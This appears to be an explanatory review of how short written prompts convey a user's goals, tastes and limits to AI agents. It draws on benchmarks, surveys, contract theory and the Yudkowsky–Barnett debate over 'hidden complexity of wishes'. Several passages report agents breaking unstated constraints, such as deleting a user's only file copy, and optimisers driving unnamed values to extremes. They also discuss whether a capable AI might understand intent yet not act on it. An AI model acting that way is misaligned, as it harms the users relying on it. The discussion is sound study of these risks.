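# Communicating Preferences to AI Agents Through Short Written Prompts

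## Prompts, preferences and delegation

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out tasks on a person's behalf. The person usually gives it a few sentences of instructions in ordinary language, and the agent makes the choices those instructions leave open. Economists, lawyers and computer scientists have asked how much of what the person wants these instructions convey. The central experiments date from 2025 and 2026.

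*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent buys the cheapest ticket, which is non-refundable and includes an extremely long layover. The traveller would have wanted to avoid such a layover but hadn't told the agent so.

In economics and law, the traveller is called the principal, the person on whose behalf someone or something else acts. The agent is software built on a large language model, and the traveller's instruction is the prompt. A language model by itself takes in text and produces more text. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes an agent as a language model combined with resources for planning, memory and using tools such as a search engine or a payment service. The agent works in a loop. A surrounding program, called the harness,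 gives the model the prompt and other relevant text, and the model replies with a proposed action, such as a search for fares. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the text and runs the model again for the next step. The prompt steers the agent because it is part of the text the model uses to work out each step, but it does not change the model itself. Where the prompt leaves a point open, the agent follows a default, which may come from the model's training or from the company that deploys it.

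A prompt is underspecified when it fits several courses of action and the principal prefers some of them to others. Read literally, the traveller's request picks out one ticket, which the agent bought. But someone who asks for the cheapest flight normally means the cheapest one they would put up with, and the prompt did not specify which flights were acceptable. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist whom Kolt quotes, has observed that when people leave something they care about out of an objective, a system that optimises the rest will often push the omitted thing to an extreme, as happened here with the length of the layover.

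### Goals, tastes and limits

The traveller's prompt might have needed to convey a goal, tastes and limits. The goal is what the principal wants to have at the end, here a seat on a plane that reaches Washington in time. Tastes rank the ways of achieving the goal, weighing hours against dollars, one stop against two, or a night flight against a lost working day. Limits rule out certain actions, such as making a nonrefundable payment, however well they would serve the goal. The scope of the task is the set of actions the principal has authorised. In the example, the word "cheapest" expresses a taste as though it were the only one, and the prompt contains no limits.

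The effect of a gap in a prompt depends on what is missing. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote complete instructions for 48 computer tasks, then made versions in which one kind of information was vague or absent: the goal, the constraints, or the context (such as which file to use or which source to trust). They ran five models in four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. When the goal was unclear, the share of runs that completed the task fell by 57.2 percentage points compared with the complete instruction. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73.0 points. A missing goal therefore tends to be noticeable, because the work stays unfinished or the agent asks, whereas a missing constraint can go unnoticed because the finished task looks fine. The benchmark did not test tastes,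 since each task had one intended outcome and there were no alternatives to rank, so evidence about tastes has to come from other kinds of experiments.

Delegable preferences are those the principal is content to let the agent act on without asking again. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain for individuals with parties such as landlords, insurers and refund desks, includes written examples. Each agent receives a mandate that lets it accept an offer on its own at a set threshold and sets a value below which it must never accept. In 28% of the situations, the mandate also leaves the principal to decide whether the agent may share certain protected documents. In 47%, it forbids any mention of one sensitive fact that would be tempting to use.

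Whether a user can delegate a preference depends on what the agent would do as well as on the preference itself. The traveller may be happy for the agent to choose between two airlines but still want to see the itinerary before the agent pays. A clear preference does not imply permission, since an agent could know exactly which flight the traveller likes best and not be allowed to buy it.

### What people would hand over

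In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults which tasks they would give to an AI agent. The survey ran from April to July 2026 and covered 45 tasks, five in each of nine areas of life. Each respondent rated one randomly drawn task from each area, for a total of 2,601 ratings. For the main question, respondents assumed that an AI system could do the whole task and rated how much of it they would want the system to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

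Respondents wanted the agent to do everything in 15.0% of the ratings and nothing in 16.0%, with the rest in between. Travel had the highest average rating, 2.40, followed by communication at 2.37. Learning, household management and personal finance came next. Workplace tasks, physical health and creative work all averaged slightly below 2. Mental health and emotional support had the lowest average, 1.51, and 31.8% of respondents wanted no automation in that area. Respondents were divided on personal finance, where 17.0% would have handed over the whole task, one of the higher shares, and 18.7% none of it.

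Trust in the agent was the factor most strongly associated with willingness to delegate. Respondents who trusted the agent one point more on a five-point scale wanted about 0.47 points more automation, after adjustment for other factors. Those who expected savings or had already used AI for the same task also wanted to delegate more, while those who worried that life would become less fulfilling wanted to delegate less. Privacy concerns were not independently associated with willingness to delegate.

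Survey respondents who wanted at least some automation also described in their own words how the AI should do the task. Many wanted the agent to do the preparatory work but leave the final decision to them. One respondent wanted it to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues call this bounded autonomy. They argue that a single scale of automation conflates how much of a task an agent carries out with who holds final authority over it.

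The paper's counts support the label less strongly than its quotations do. Of 2,156 usable answers, 48.0% asked the agent to perform the task or produce the result itself, 66.2% asked for help or collaboration, and 25.6% asked for both. Only 8.8% explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for the respondent. The question did not mention approval, so respondents who left it out may have been content to do without it or may have taken it for granted, and an agent given their answers as instructions could not tell which.

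The respondents were judging imagined agents, and 88.2% called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI, so the absolute scores are a poor guide to what the general public would accept. The ranking of the nine areas is more reliable because the same people rated all of them. But "travel" covered packing lists and restaurant tips as well as booking, and each task drew fewer than 60 ratings on average, so a high score for travel does not mean that people would let an agent pay for a non-refundable ticket unasked.

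### An agent with no rival interest

Economists have long studied delegation as the principal-agent problem. In the standard account, as Kolt describes it, the agent has its own incentives and knows things the principal does not. For example, a job candidate knows more about their own competence than the employer does, and the employer may later struggle to tell whether the work was done well. Agency costs are the losses that arise when the agent's behaviour departs from the principal's goals, plus the expense of structuring and monitoring the work. The usual remedies are pay that rewards good results, supervision, and penalties for misconduct.

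None of these would have helped the traveller. The agent in the example had nothing to gain from the layover and followed the instructions as written. Ellis and Huang write that misalignment can arise because principals cannot fully articulate what they want, even when the agent has no preferences of its own. The agent also lacked information that only the principal could have given it, whereas in the textbook case the principal cannot see what the agent knows. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in *Agentic Interactions*, had people write instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf. In their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025), they refer to a new type of information asymmetry and to "specification hazard".

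The contrast is less clear outside an experiment. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that several parties steer an agent: the user who writes the prompt, the company that trains the model, the platform built around it and the tools it calls. Any of these except the user may build in preferences that differ from the user's. If the booking platform had earned a commission on that fare, the traveller would have faced both the old problem and the new one, and could hardly have distinguished them by looking at the ticket alone. Experimenters avoid this confusion by choosing tasks in which no outside party has a stake. Ellis and Huang used choices between lotteries, where they saw nothing in the model's training that would stop it from following a stated attitude to risk.

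Human agents also receive incomplete instructions, which economists treat as a case of incomplete contracts. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of American agency law, an agent must interpret instructions by reasonably inferring what the principal wants, and in some circumstances must ask. The *Restatement* does not count computer programs as legal agents, and Kolt uses its principles to think about AI agents without claiming that they are binding. Still, the principles suggest that a bad outcome after a short prompt can result as much from the agent's poor inference as from the principal's poor expression.

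### Measuring whether the preference got through

A stated preference is what a person says or writes about their wishes, and a revealed preference is what their choices show. A traveller who has paid extra for a short connection on each of the last five trips has revealed a preference about layovers without stating it. In principle, a statement can be as precise as its author likes, while a handful of choices will be consistent with many different preferences. But Ellis and Huang note that people may find it hard to say what they want, in which case an agent can learn more from their choices than from their prompts.

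One measure of success, based on revealed preference, is the match rate, the share of new decisions in which the agent's choice equals the one the principal made. If a principal makes 13 new choices and the agent, working from the prompt alone, picks the same option in nine, the match rate is 9/13, or about 69%. This figure means little without a baseline. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, agents worked from a prompt the person had written or from some of the person's past choices between lotteries. An agent given neither still matched 65% of choices, well above the 50% of a coin toss, presumably because people often make similar choices under risk. The match rate also counts every mismatch equally, whether the options were nearly tied or the agent made a serious mistake. And it treats the person's own choice as correct. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that this is a problem when the two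 kinds of preference diverge, for example because of present bias, the pull of immediate rewards. If someone swears off long layovers but keeps booking them to save forty dollars, it is unclear which preference the agent should follow.

Another approach fixes the goal in advance and measures how much money the agent earns. This suits bargaining, where researchers can assume that a seller wants a high price, and it allows them to compare results across people. But earnings depend on the agent's skill as well as the prompt, so researchers have to use the same model for everyone before attributing differences in earnings to the prompts. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studies the agents' skill by holding the payoff objective constant and comparing their bargaining with the equilibrium that game theory predicts.

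Payoff also leaves out whatever the principal cared about besides money. The agent that bought the Washington ticket, for example, would get a perfect score if judged only on price. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that human traders appeared to follow unwritten rules of fairness. It recommends that evaluators consider how an agent negotiates and whether its strategy fits the person's intent and risk tolerance, as well as deals and surplus.

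The remaining measure is whether the agent respected limits that nobody stated. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests this with 205 simulated scenarios. In one kind of scenario, a user asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space, and the agent should work out that it needs to keep active projects and files without a backup. An agent passes a scenario only if it meets every criterion on a list. The best of the 16 models tested, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of the scenarios. That figure does not estimate how often agents go wrong on everyday requests, because the benchmark kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed and at least one had passed.

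A deeper weakness is that these tests judge an agent by what their designers think a user would expect, which may not be what the particular user expects. Some travellers would take the long layover and the non-refundable fare to save money. In *Implicit Intelligence* an author refined each scenario, and two experts had to agree that users share its hidden requirements. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) reviewed 80 tests of agent safety and security and found that 61% left their requirements implicit, relying on a notion of common sense that varied from one test to the next. Huang and colleagues likewise score an agent against restrictions that some versions of the task never disclose, so an agent can fail for breaking a rule it could not have known.

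## How much a short text can convey

### Counting the possibilities

Suppose a traveller judges flights by ten yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the flight is direct, leaves after eight in the morning or has a refundable ticket. The traveller could rank these attributes by importance in 10! ways, or about 3.6 million. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Telling an agent only the ranking takes log₂(10!), or about 22 bits.

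Ranking the flights themselves can take far more information. Ten yes-or-no attributes combine into 1,024 different bundles, and in principle a traveller could rank those bundles in any of 1,024! orders. Specifying one order takes log₂(1024!), or about 8,770 bits. Even just sorting the bundles into a better half and a worse half would take about 1,019 bits.

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated how much information English carries by having people guess a passage letter by letter. They guessed many letters correctly, which means those letters carried little new information. His estimates ran from about 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter, so one bit per character is a fair round figure. At that rate, a prompt of 239 characters, the average in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, would carry about 240 bits. That is ten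 times what the ranking of attributes needs, but an arbitrary ranking of the bundles would need nearly 9,000 characters, or roughly 1,500 words.

These figures limit how many preferences a prompt can tell apart, not how complicated each preference can be. "Book the same trip as last year" settles dozens of details if the agent has last year's itinerary. A shared rule can also let a short message settle many details. Suppose the agent knows that the traveller compares flights on the most important attribute, moves to the next attribute only when there is a tie, and so on. If the agent also knows which answer the traveller prefers on each attribute, the 22-bit order of importance fixes the whole ranking of 1,024 bundles.

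Less restrictive preference rules take longer messages to describe. If the traveller gives each of ten attributes a weight and adds up the weights, at seven bits each they take 70 bits, which still fits in an average prompt. But attributes often interact. For example, a long layover may be fine if the airport has a hotel. Adding weights for all 45 pairs of attributes would take another 315 bits, and the total of 385 is more than an average prompt carries. A short text is therefore enough only if the preferences have a simple structure that the writer and the reader share.

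The agent doesn't need the whole ranking to make one booking. If 50 flights are on sale, naming the best one takes less than six bits. But the traveller hasn't seen the 50 flights, which is often why they delegated the task. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) models this as delegated search. The user knows their utility function, which scores every conceivable option, but doesn't know which options are available. The agent knows the available options but not the utility function. The user sends the agent a stated utility function u′, and the agent returns the available option x with the highest value of u′(x) − γ(x), where γ is a penalty that the agent's designer uses to steer it away from certain options.

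The penalty can give the user a reason to misstate their tastes. A user who knew the penalty exactly could cancel it by adding the same amount to their stated utility. But Immorlica and colleagues show that such an adjustment can backfire when the user is unsure which options are available. For example, a traveller who thinks an agent is biased against budget airlines might claim to love them, and end up on one even though a much better flight cost only five dollars more.

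### What the reader supplies

People routinely convey more than their words literally mean. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice proposed that this works because listeners assume a speaker is cooperating and following certain maxims: to give as much information as the listener needs and no more, to say what they believe to be true, to be relevant, and to be clear. In one of his examples, a passer-by tells a driver who has run out of petrol that there is a garage round the corner. The driver concludes that the garage is probably open, since otherwise the remark would be no help.

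A helpful reader of the request for the cheapest flight to Washington can reason the same way. The traveller wrote as much as they thought a sensible reader would need. They didn't rule out a 20-hour layover because they didn't expect anyone to consider one.

Michael Frank and Noah Goodman turned this kind of reasoning into a calculation in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012). In the rational speech act model, which grew out of their work, a listener imagines a speaker who is in turn imagining a simpler, literal-minded listener. If m is a possible meaning and w a possible wording, the model has three steps:

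Literal listener: L₀(m | w) ∝ [w fits m] × P(m)

Speaker: S₁(w | m) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(m | w) − C(w)])

Pragmatic listener: L₁(m | w) ∝ S₁(w | m) × P(m)

The sign ∝ means the values still need rescaling to add up to 1. The term [w fits m] equals 1 if the wording is literally compatible with the meaning and 0 if it isn't. P(m) is the prior, the probability the listener gave each meaning before hearing anything. C(w) is the effort the speaker needs to produce the wording, and α measures how consistently the speaker picks the most effective wording.

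For the flight request, suppose the agent gives a prior of 0.9 to "the cheapest reasonable flight" and 0.1 to "literally the cheapest flight". The traveller can write "the cheapest flight", which fits both meanings, or add a sentence ruling out long layovers, which fits only "the cheapest reasonable flight". Someone who wants literally the cheapest flight always uses the short wording. Someone who wants a reasonable one uses it with probability 0.8 and otherwise adds the sentence. (The model gives 0.8 if α is 1 and the extra sentence costs 1.5 units of effort.) After reading the short wording, the agent's probability that the traveller wants a reasonable flight is

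(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.0) = 0.72 / 0.82 ≈ 0.88.

The agent reached the sensible reading almost entirely because of its prior, which gave that reading a probability of 0.90. The traveller's words lowered that probability slightly, because people who want the literal cheapest option are a little more likely to use the short wording. If the extra sentence had taken no effort to write, the probability would have fallen to 0.81, since leaving it out would have been stronger evidence that the traveller didn't mind a layover.

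Suppose the traveller is instead a student who would happily sleep on an airport floor to save money. The agent reads the same words, again gives the reasonable flight a probability of 0.88, and books a more expensive flight than the student wanted. An agent that began with the opposite prior, 0.1 for the reasonable flight and 0.9 for the literal cheapest, would have ended at 0.08 for the reasonable flight, so the words don't correct a prior that is wrong for this person.

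The student could correct the agent with different words. To overcome a prior of nine to one, they need a wording that people who want the literal cheapest flight use more than nine times as often as other people do, such as "the cheapest flight, however long the layover". But they have to realise that the agent would otherwise assume something else. The speaker in the model knows the listener's prior, but someone writing to an unfamiliar agent may not know its defaults, and may not think of their own tastes as unusual.

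Reducing the request to two meanings also leaves out much of the difficulty. An agent that correctly infers the traveller wants a "reasonable" flight still doesn't know whether a six-hour layover is reasonable. A fuller calculation would need a prior over all possible layover limits, and the words "the cheapest flight" do little to distinguish a limit of four hours from one of eight.

### Contracts with gaps

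Lawyers and economists have dealt with the same problem in contracts between people. They call a contract complete if it specifies what should happen in every possible state of the world. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, list the reasons real contracts are incomplete and argue that the same reasons apply when designers specify an objective for an AI system. People can't foresee every circumstance. Thinking through and drafting more terms may not be worth the effort. Some things are hard to describe unambiguously or to verify. The parties may also leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate once they know more. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, where a complete contract would have to cover every possible pair of input and output.

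All of these reasons apply to a prompt of a few sentences, and some are good reasons for keeping it short. A traveller who spends an hour writing instructions to save ten minutes of searching has wasted time. The quality of a prompt therefore depends partly on how well the reader fills the gaps that the writer sensibly left.

Law and custom supply much of what a contract between people leaves out, in the form of implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot rewarded for moving boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward doesn't depend on vases. A human worker paid per box would walk round it. The worker's contract doesn't mention vases either, but a worker who ignored its implied terms might have to pay for the vase, lose the job or feel ashamed.

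Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that anyone could supply the implied terms by writing a list of norms into the machine, because the right answer varies too much. If the boxes contain medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, the vase doesn't matter, unless perhaps it is sacred to the patients. They conclude that AI systems need a way to consult the norms of the community they are working in. They were writing about systems that learned from rewards, before language models were in general use. Language models are trained on huge amounts of human writing, which at least includes a great deal about everyday norms, such as what people think of someone who breaks a vase.

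Legal standards can refer to a large body of norms in a few words. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) proposes using them to communicate with AI systems because no one can specify in advance how they would judge every action. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who must act in another person's interest. An instruction to act as a fiduciary is short, but it can refer to centuries of cases about loyalty and care, if the agent knows them. Like "the same trip as last year", it relies on a shared record.

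But implied terms supply a community's norms, and many of the traveller's preferences are personal. People widely agree that a worker shouldn't smash a vase, but they have no comparable norm on whether saving 60 dollars is worth three extra hours at an airport. An agent could know the law and customs perfectly and still have to guess which the traveller would choose.

Contract economics also suggests that naming only the most easily measured part of a goal can do harm. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on jobs that combine several tasks. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get more test preparation and less creative problem-solving, and might do better to pay a fixed salary. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also draws on Holmström and Milgrom's models to explain how optimising a measurable stand-in leads an agent away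 from the principal's goal. By analogy, the less precise request for "a decent flight at a fair price" could serve the traveller better than "the cheapest flight" because it leaves the agent a reason to consider comfort.

### When an optimiser ignores what you left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models mathematically how much harm can result from leaving out something a person cares about. In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and wants more of each. Resources are limited, so once they are fully used, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to increase the proxy as much as possible.

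They prove that if this process settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. If one of these attributes were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. This would improve the robot's score, so the state would not be final.

Overall utility can rise even when a system drives some attributes to their minimum. In the paper's example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The highest possible total is therefore 20, with each attribute at 5. If the minimum for each attribute is zero, a system that maximises only revenue and engagement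 quality raises each of these to about 7.1 and drives the other two to zero, for a total of about 14.1. That would be a loss if the total started at 18 but a gain if it started at 10. In the paper's own simulation, which starts with high diversity and well-being, utility at first rises but eventually falls below its starting level, whichever two attributes the designers choose.

Another theorem states when the loss can be arbitrarily large. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall low enough. Diminishing returns help to produce the first condition because each further gain the robot makes in the named attributes is worth less to the person, while the sacrifices continue.

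The theorem partly fits the request for the cheapest flight, since airlines charge for comfort and an agent can often cut the fare by accepting a worse journey. Otherwise, the booking is much safer than the situation the theorem describes. The agent chooses from a finite list of tickets, so the traveller can lose no more than the difference between the best and worst tickets. More importantly, the robot in the theorem ignores everything outside its stated objective, while a language model that interprets "cheapest" as "cheapest reasonable" has added its own terms to the objective. The theorem applies to the language model only where neither the prompt nor the agent's defaults cover something the traveller cares about.

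One way Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider to limit the damage is for the robot to keep every unmentioned attribute at its current level. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, provided the proxy scores the named attributes as the person would value them with the others at that level. A traveller could approximate this in a few words by writing "cheaper than my usual flight but otherwise like it". The agent would need to know the usual flight, though, and it is generally hard to make an agent preserve things nobody has listed.

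Alternatively, the person can update the objective as the work proceeds. The best attributes to name are then those with the greatest sensitivity, meaning the most utility gained for the resources used, given the current situation. Naming these provably produces an improvement for small enough changes, as long as the robot doesn't waste resources by lowering unmentioned attributes for no benefit. The person then has to name new attributes as the situation changes. So the advice for someone with only a few sentences is to use them on the attributes where a small improvement would matter most now, and not to expect the same sentences to keep working indefinitely.

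How much a gap matters also depends on what the agent contributes. People hire financial advisers despite the fees because the advisers know more than they do. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) works out when delegating to an AI agent makes sense in this way. A principal should prefer to delegate every possible decision only if the agent's values match theirs almost perfectly and they also trust its beliefs. For a particular kind of decision, delegation can be worthwhile despite substantial misalignment if the agent is better informed or can reach better options. This is somewhat reassuring for the author of a short prompt, who usually wants to delegate a single task, such as booking a flight.

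### Imperfect copies of a person

In *Artificial Intelligence Clones*, Liang (2025) studies what happens when an agent represents a person slightly inaccurately and searches a very large number of options. Her main example is dating. Each person is a point in a k-dimensional space of personality attributes and wants a partner as close to that point as possible. They can meet a few people and choose the closest, or join a platform where AI clones meet on their behalf. Each clone's position is the person's true position plus random error in every attribute. The platform picks the closest pair of clones, but the user's satisfaction depends on the distance between the real people.

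With a single attribute, the platform does well. Liang calculates that with a small error, a standard deviation of 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, someone would need to meet 17 people in person to find a better match than a platform with unlimited members would. Meeting enough people in person always does better, though, because it eventually leads to a nearly perfect match, while the platform may pair people who don't match even when their clones match exactly.

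Liang proves that, for any fixed level of error, only two meetings give a better expected match than a platform of any size once there are enough attributes. In her simulation with 10,000 candidates and an error variance of 0.05 in each attribute, this happens at about 150 attributes. In high dimensions, random points are all far apart and at similar distances, so errors increasingly determine which pair of clones is closest.

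With 150 attributes, two meetings have little advantage over the platform because neither method works well. Liang's formulas measure distance on a scale from 0, a perfect match, to 1, the worst. For k attributes, the expected distance is k/(k + 1) after one random meeting, and choosing the better of two people reduces it by k/((2k + 1)(k + 1)). At k = 150, the expected distance is 0.993 for one meeting and 0.990 for two, so two meetings can beat the platform by only about 0.003.

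How the model adds attributes also matters. The space keeps the same radius as the number of attributes grows, so people differ less on each one, while the error in each stays the same. At 150 attributes, the error variance in each clone is more than seven times the true variance between people. A platform whose errors shrank along with these differences would do better. Liang notes that, for a fixed number of attributes, the expected distance to the best match falls to zero as the clones become perfectly accurate.

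For short prompts, however, assuming a constant error may be too optimistic. A 240-bit message has 24 bits for each of ten attributes but only 1.6 bits for each of 150, so a writer who covers more attributes must describe each one less precisely. Liang applies the model to a family that describes its ideal home to an AI system, which then evaluates houses against the description. The family may recognise the right house when they walk in without being able to say why.

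Liang's theorem matters only if people care about many independent attributes. If a few attributes decide most of the outcome, or if the rest can be predicted from them, a short description is enough. Liang cites studies of romantic compatibility that failed to reduce it to a few traits. Choosing a flight probably depends on fewer attributes than choosing a partner, so her theorem is a poor guide to it. Researchers are also testing real clones, which they build from interviews, public writing or surveys. *Who are you?* (2026) describes how they compare the clones with the people they imitate, using standard questionnaires and economic games. These comparisons can measure the size of the clones' errors, which Liang's model takes as given.

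Imperfect descriptions can also favour some options over others for no good reason. In an extension of the model, Liang divides the candidates into two groups with identical personalities but gives one group more accurate clones. On a large platform, the user is more likely to match with someone from that group. An agent that searches for houses might similarly favour those with detailed listings.

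### The dispute over wishes

The most pessimistic view of short instructions comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner's mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't understand English, so the owner identifies her with a photograph and asks for her to be as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the owner rules out explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck.

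Yudkowsky argues that adding exceptions would never be enough, because the owner cares about far more than anyone could list, including her life, her health, her state of mind, and even the family dog. A finite message could in principle describe all the judgments a person would make, but he points out that it need not be short. He concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", and that a genie is safe only if it shares all the wisher's judgment criteria.

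Many people thought that language models had weakened this argument. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, observed that GPT-4 generally did what he intended rather than what he literally asked, and that it gave sensible answers to ethical questions. He distinguished the problem of specifying what people value in a form a machine can use from the problem of making the machine pursue it. He argued that researchers at MIRI had treated both as hard, and that GPT-4 had shown the specification problem to be easier than they had suggested. He did not claim to have shown that GPT-4 cared about human values.

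The reply, as Barnett summarises it, is that a sufficiently intelligent system would know what people wanted but might not act on that knowledge, so the difficulty was never about understanding. In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to his essay rejecting the claim that he had expected superintelligent machines to misunderstand human values. He wrote that the essay was about how complex those values are, which matters because of how much a designer would have to get a machine to want.

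Distinguishing the prompt from its reader resolves part of the disagreement. The Outcome Pump has no prior knowledge of what people usually mean, so its owner has to put everything into the wish. A language model has learned a great deal about human preferences from its training, so a request like "Get my mother out of the building" only needs to point to that knowledge. Yudkowsky's claim about length can therefore be true of the prompt and the model together but not of the prompt alone. The scope of the task also matters. An agent that can only search for and buy flights cannot blow up a building, so its instructions don't need to rule that out.

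Barnett's evidence is strongest where people agree. Almost everyone wants their mother out of the building alive, and a model that judges outcomes about as well as an average person will get this right. But an average person's judgment is a poor guide to what a student wants if that student prefers the cheapest ticket regardless of the layover. Even if Barnett is correct, understanding ordinary intent gives the agent a good prior, which still has to fit the particular principal.

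The distinction between understanding and acting also matters for everyday agents, whatever its importance for superintelligent ones. In *is hidden complexity of wishes problem solved*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong in January 2025, the writer was confident that language models could explain how to save a grandmother from a burning house without suggesting anything bizarre, but pointed out that no robot could carry out the rescue as safely as a firefighter. Barnett can answer that GPT-4 followed instructions as intended in practice, rather than merely describing how to. But following instructions in a conversation is easier than acting through a long series of steps, where the agent has to notice at the right moment that an action would break an unstated condition.

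In the results of Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, the best model passed fewer than half of the scenarios, which shows that agents do fail at this but not why. A model that deleted a user's only copy of a file may have been unable to predict that the user would object, or it may have been able to predict this if asked but deleted the file anyway. Researchers could tell these apart by giving the same model each scenario twice, once as a question about what the user would want and once as a task to carry out. Failures on both would count against Barnett's view that models understand ordinary intent, while correct answers followed by wrong actions would support the reply.

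## Whether people can put their preferences into words

The traveller's prompt may be a poor guide to the flights they like, even for an excellent reader. The traveller may be mistaken about what drives their choices, for example believing that price matters most while nearly always paying extra to avoid a connection. They may not have a preference yet, because they have never had to choose between a night flight and losing a working day. Or they may know what they want but leave it out of the prompt.

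A follow-up question can help tell these cases apart. A traveller who left something out can answer at once, and the answer will fit their later choices. A mistaken traveller will answer just as readily, but the answer won't fit those choices. A traveller with no settled preference is likely to give different answers depending on the question's wording.

### Explaining one's own choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) made the best-known case against trusting people's explanations of their own choices. They reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. People are sometimes unaware of something that influenced them, or of their response to it. Sometimes they are aware of both but don't realize that one affected the other.

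In one experiment, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the experimenters asked about it.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices by asking themselves what would plausibly cause such a choice. Their evidence was that outsiders who only hear a description of the situation tend to offer the same explanations. If they are right, someone can write a sincere prompt that gives the agent very little information. For example, a traveller might write that price matters most because it usually does for travellers, which the agent would have assumed anyway.

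Their claim was about causes, and they accepted that people know a good deal about what they currently feel, want and intend. So "I want an aisle seat" is fairly safe to write, but "I care about price more than time" is riskier because it describes what drives a whole series of choices.

Other psychologists disputed even the claim about causes. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that *Telling More Than We Can Know* drew on a selective and incomplete set of earlier research, and that the results could be due to demand characteristics, which are features of an experiment that suggest to subjects how the researcher expects them to respond. The comparison with outsiders is open to another objection. If a person and an outsider both say that good exam results improved the person's opinion of a job applicant, both may be right, and the person may know this through introspection.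 Critics who reanalysed one study of this kind, by Nisbett and a colleague, concluded that its subjects did have some access to their mental processes.

Judgement researchers approached the question with numbers. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed their work in *Comparison of Bayesian and Regression Approaches to the Study of Information Processing in Judgment* (1971). In a typical study, an expert such as a stockbroker rates many cases, each described by the same few cues. For a company's shares, the cues might include recent earnings and trading volume. The researcher then finds the weights b₁ to bₖ that best reproduce the expert's ratings:

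rating = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here x₁ to xₖ are the values of the cues. The expert also divides 100 points among the cues to show how much they think they relied on each. The fitted weights can be compared with these points once they are converted to the same scale.

Slovic and Lichtenstein found serious discrepancies between the weights judges said they gave to different cues and the weights fitted to their actual judgments. Judges tended to overestimate how much they used minor cues and underestimate how much they relied on a few major ones. A traveller with the same bias might mention the airline, the meal and the seat in a short prompt as well as the price and the layover, even though price and layover determine nearly all of their choices.

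Fitted weights are also an imperfect standard, because several combinations of weights may fit a traveller's choices equally well if cheap flights usually have long layovers. People may also recognise their own weights more easily than they can state them. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The Assessment of Self-Insight in Judgment Policies*, found that many participants could pick out their own fitted weights from a set that included other people's.

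### When stated weights work

Market researchers have had better results from asking people directly. In the self-explicated method, a respondent rates how desirable each level of an attribute is, such as two hours or six for the length of a layover, and then how important the attribute is. To score a product, researchers multiply the desirability of its level on each attribute by the importance of that attribute, then add up the results.

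V. Srinivasan and Chan Su Park tried to improve on this method in *Surprising Robustness of the Self-Explicated Approach to Customer Preference Structure Measurement* (1997), a study of MBA students choosing jobs. They added conjoint analysis, in which respondents evaluate complete options and the researcher infers the weights from these evaluations. The stated weights alone predicted choices slightly better than the combination, although the difference was not statistically significant.

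This is compatible with the judgement studies, which compared the weights themselves. Srinivasan and Park compared predictions, and quite different weights can predict the same choices. Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that giving every cue equal weight often predicts nearly as well as the best-fitting weights.

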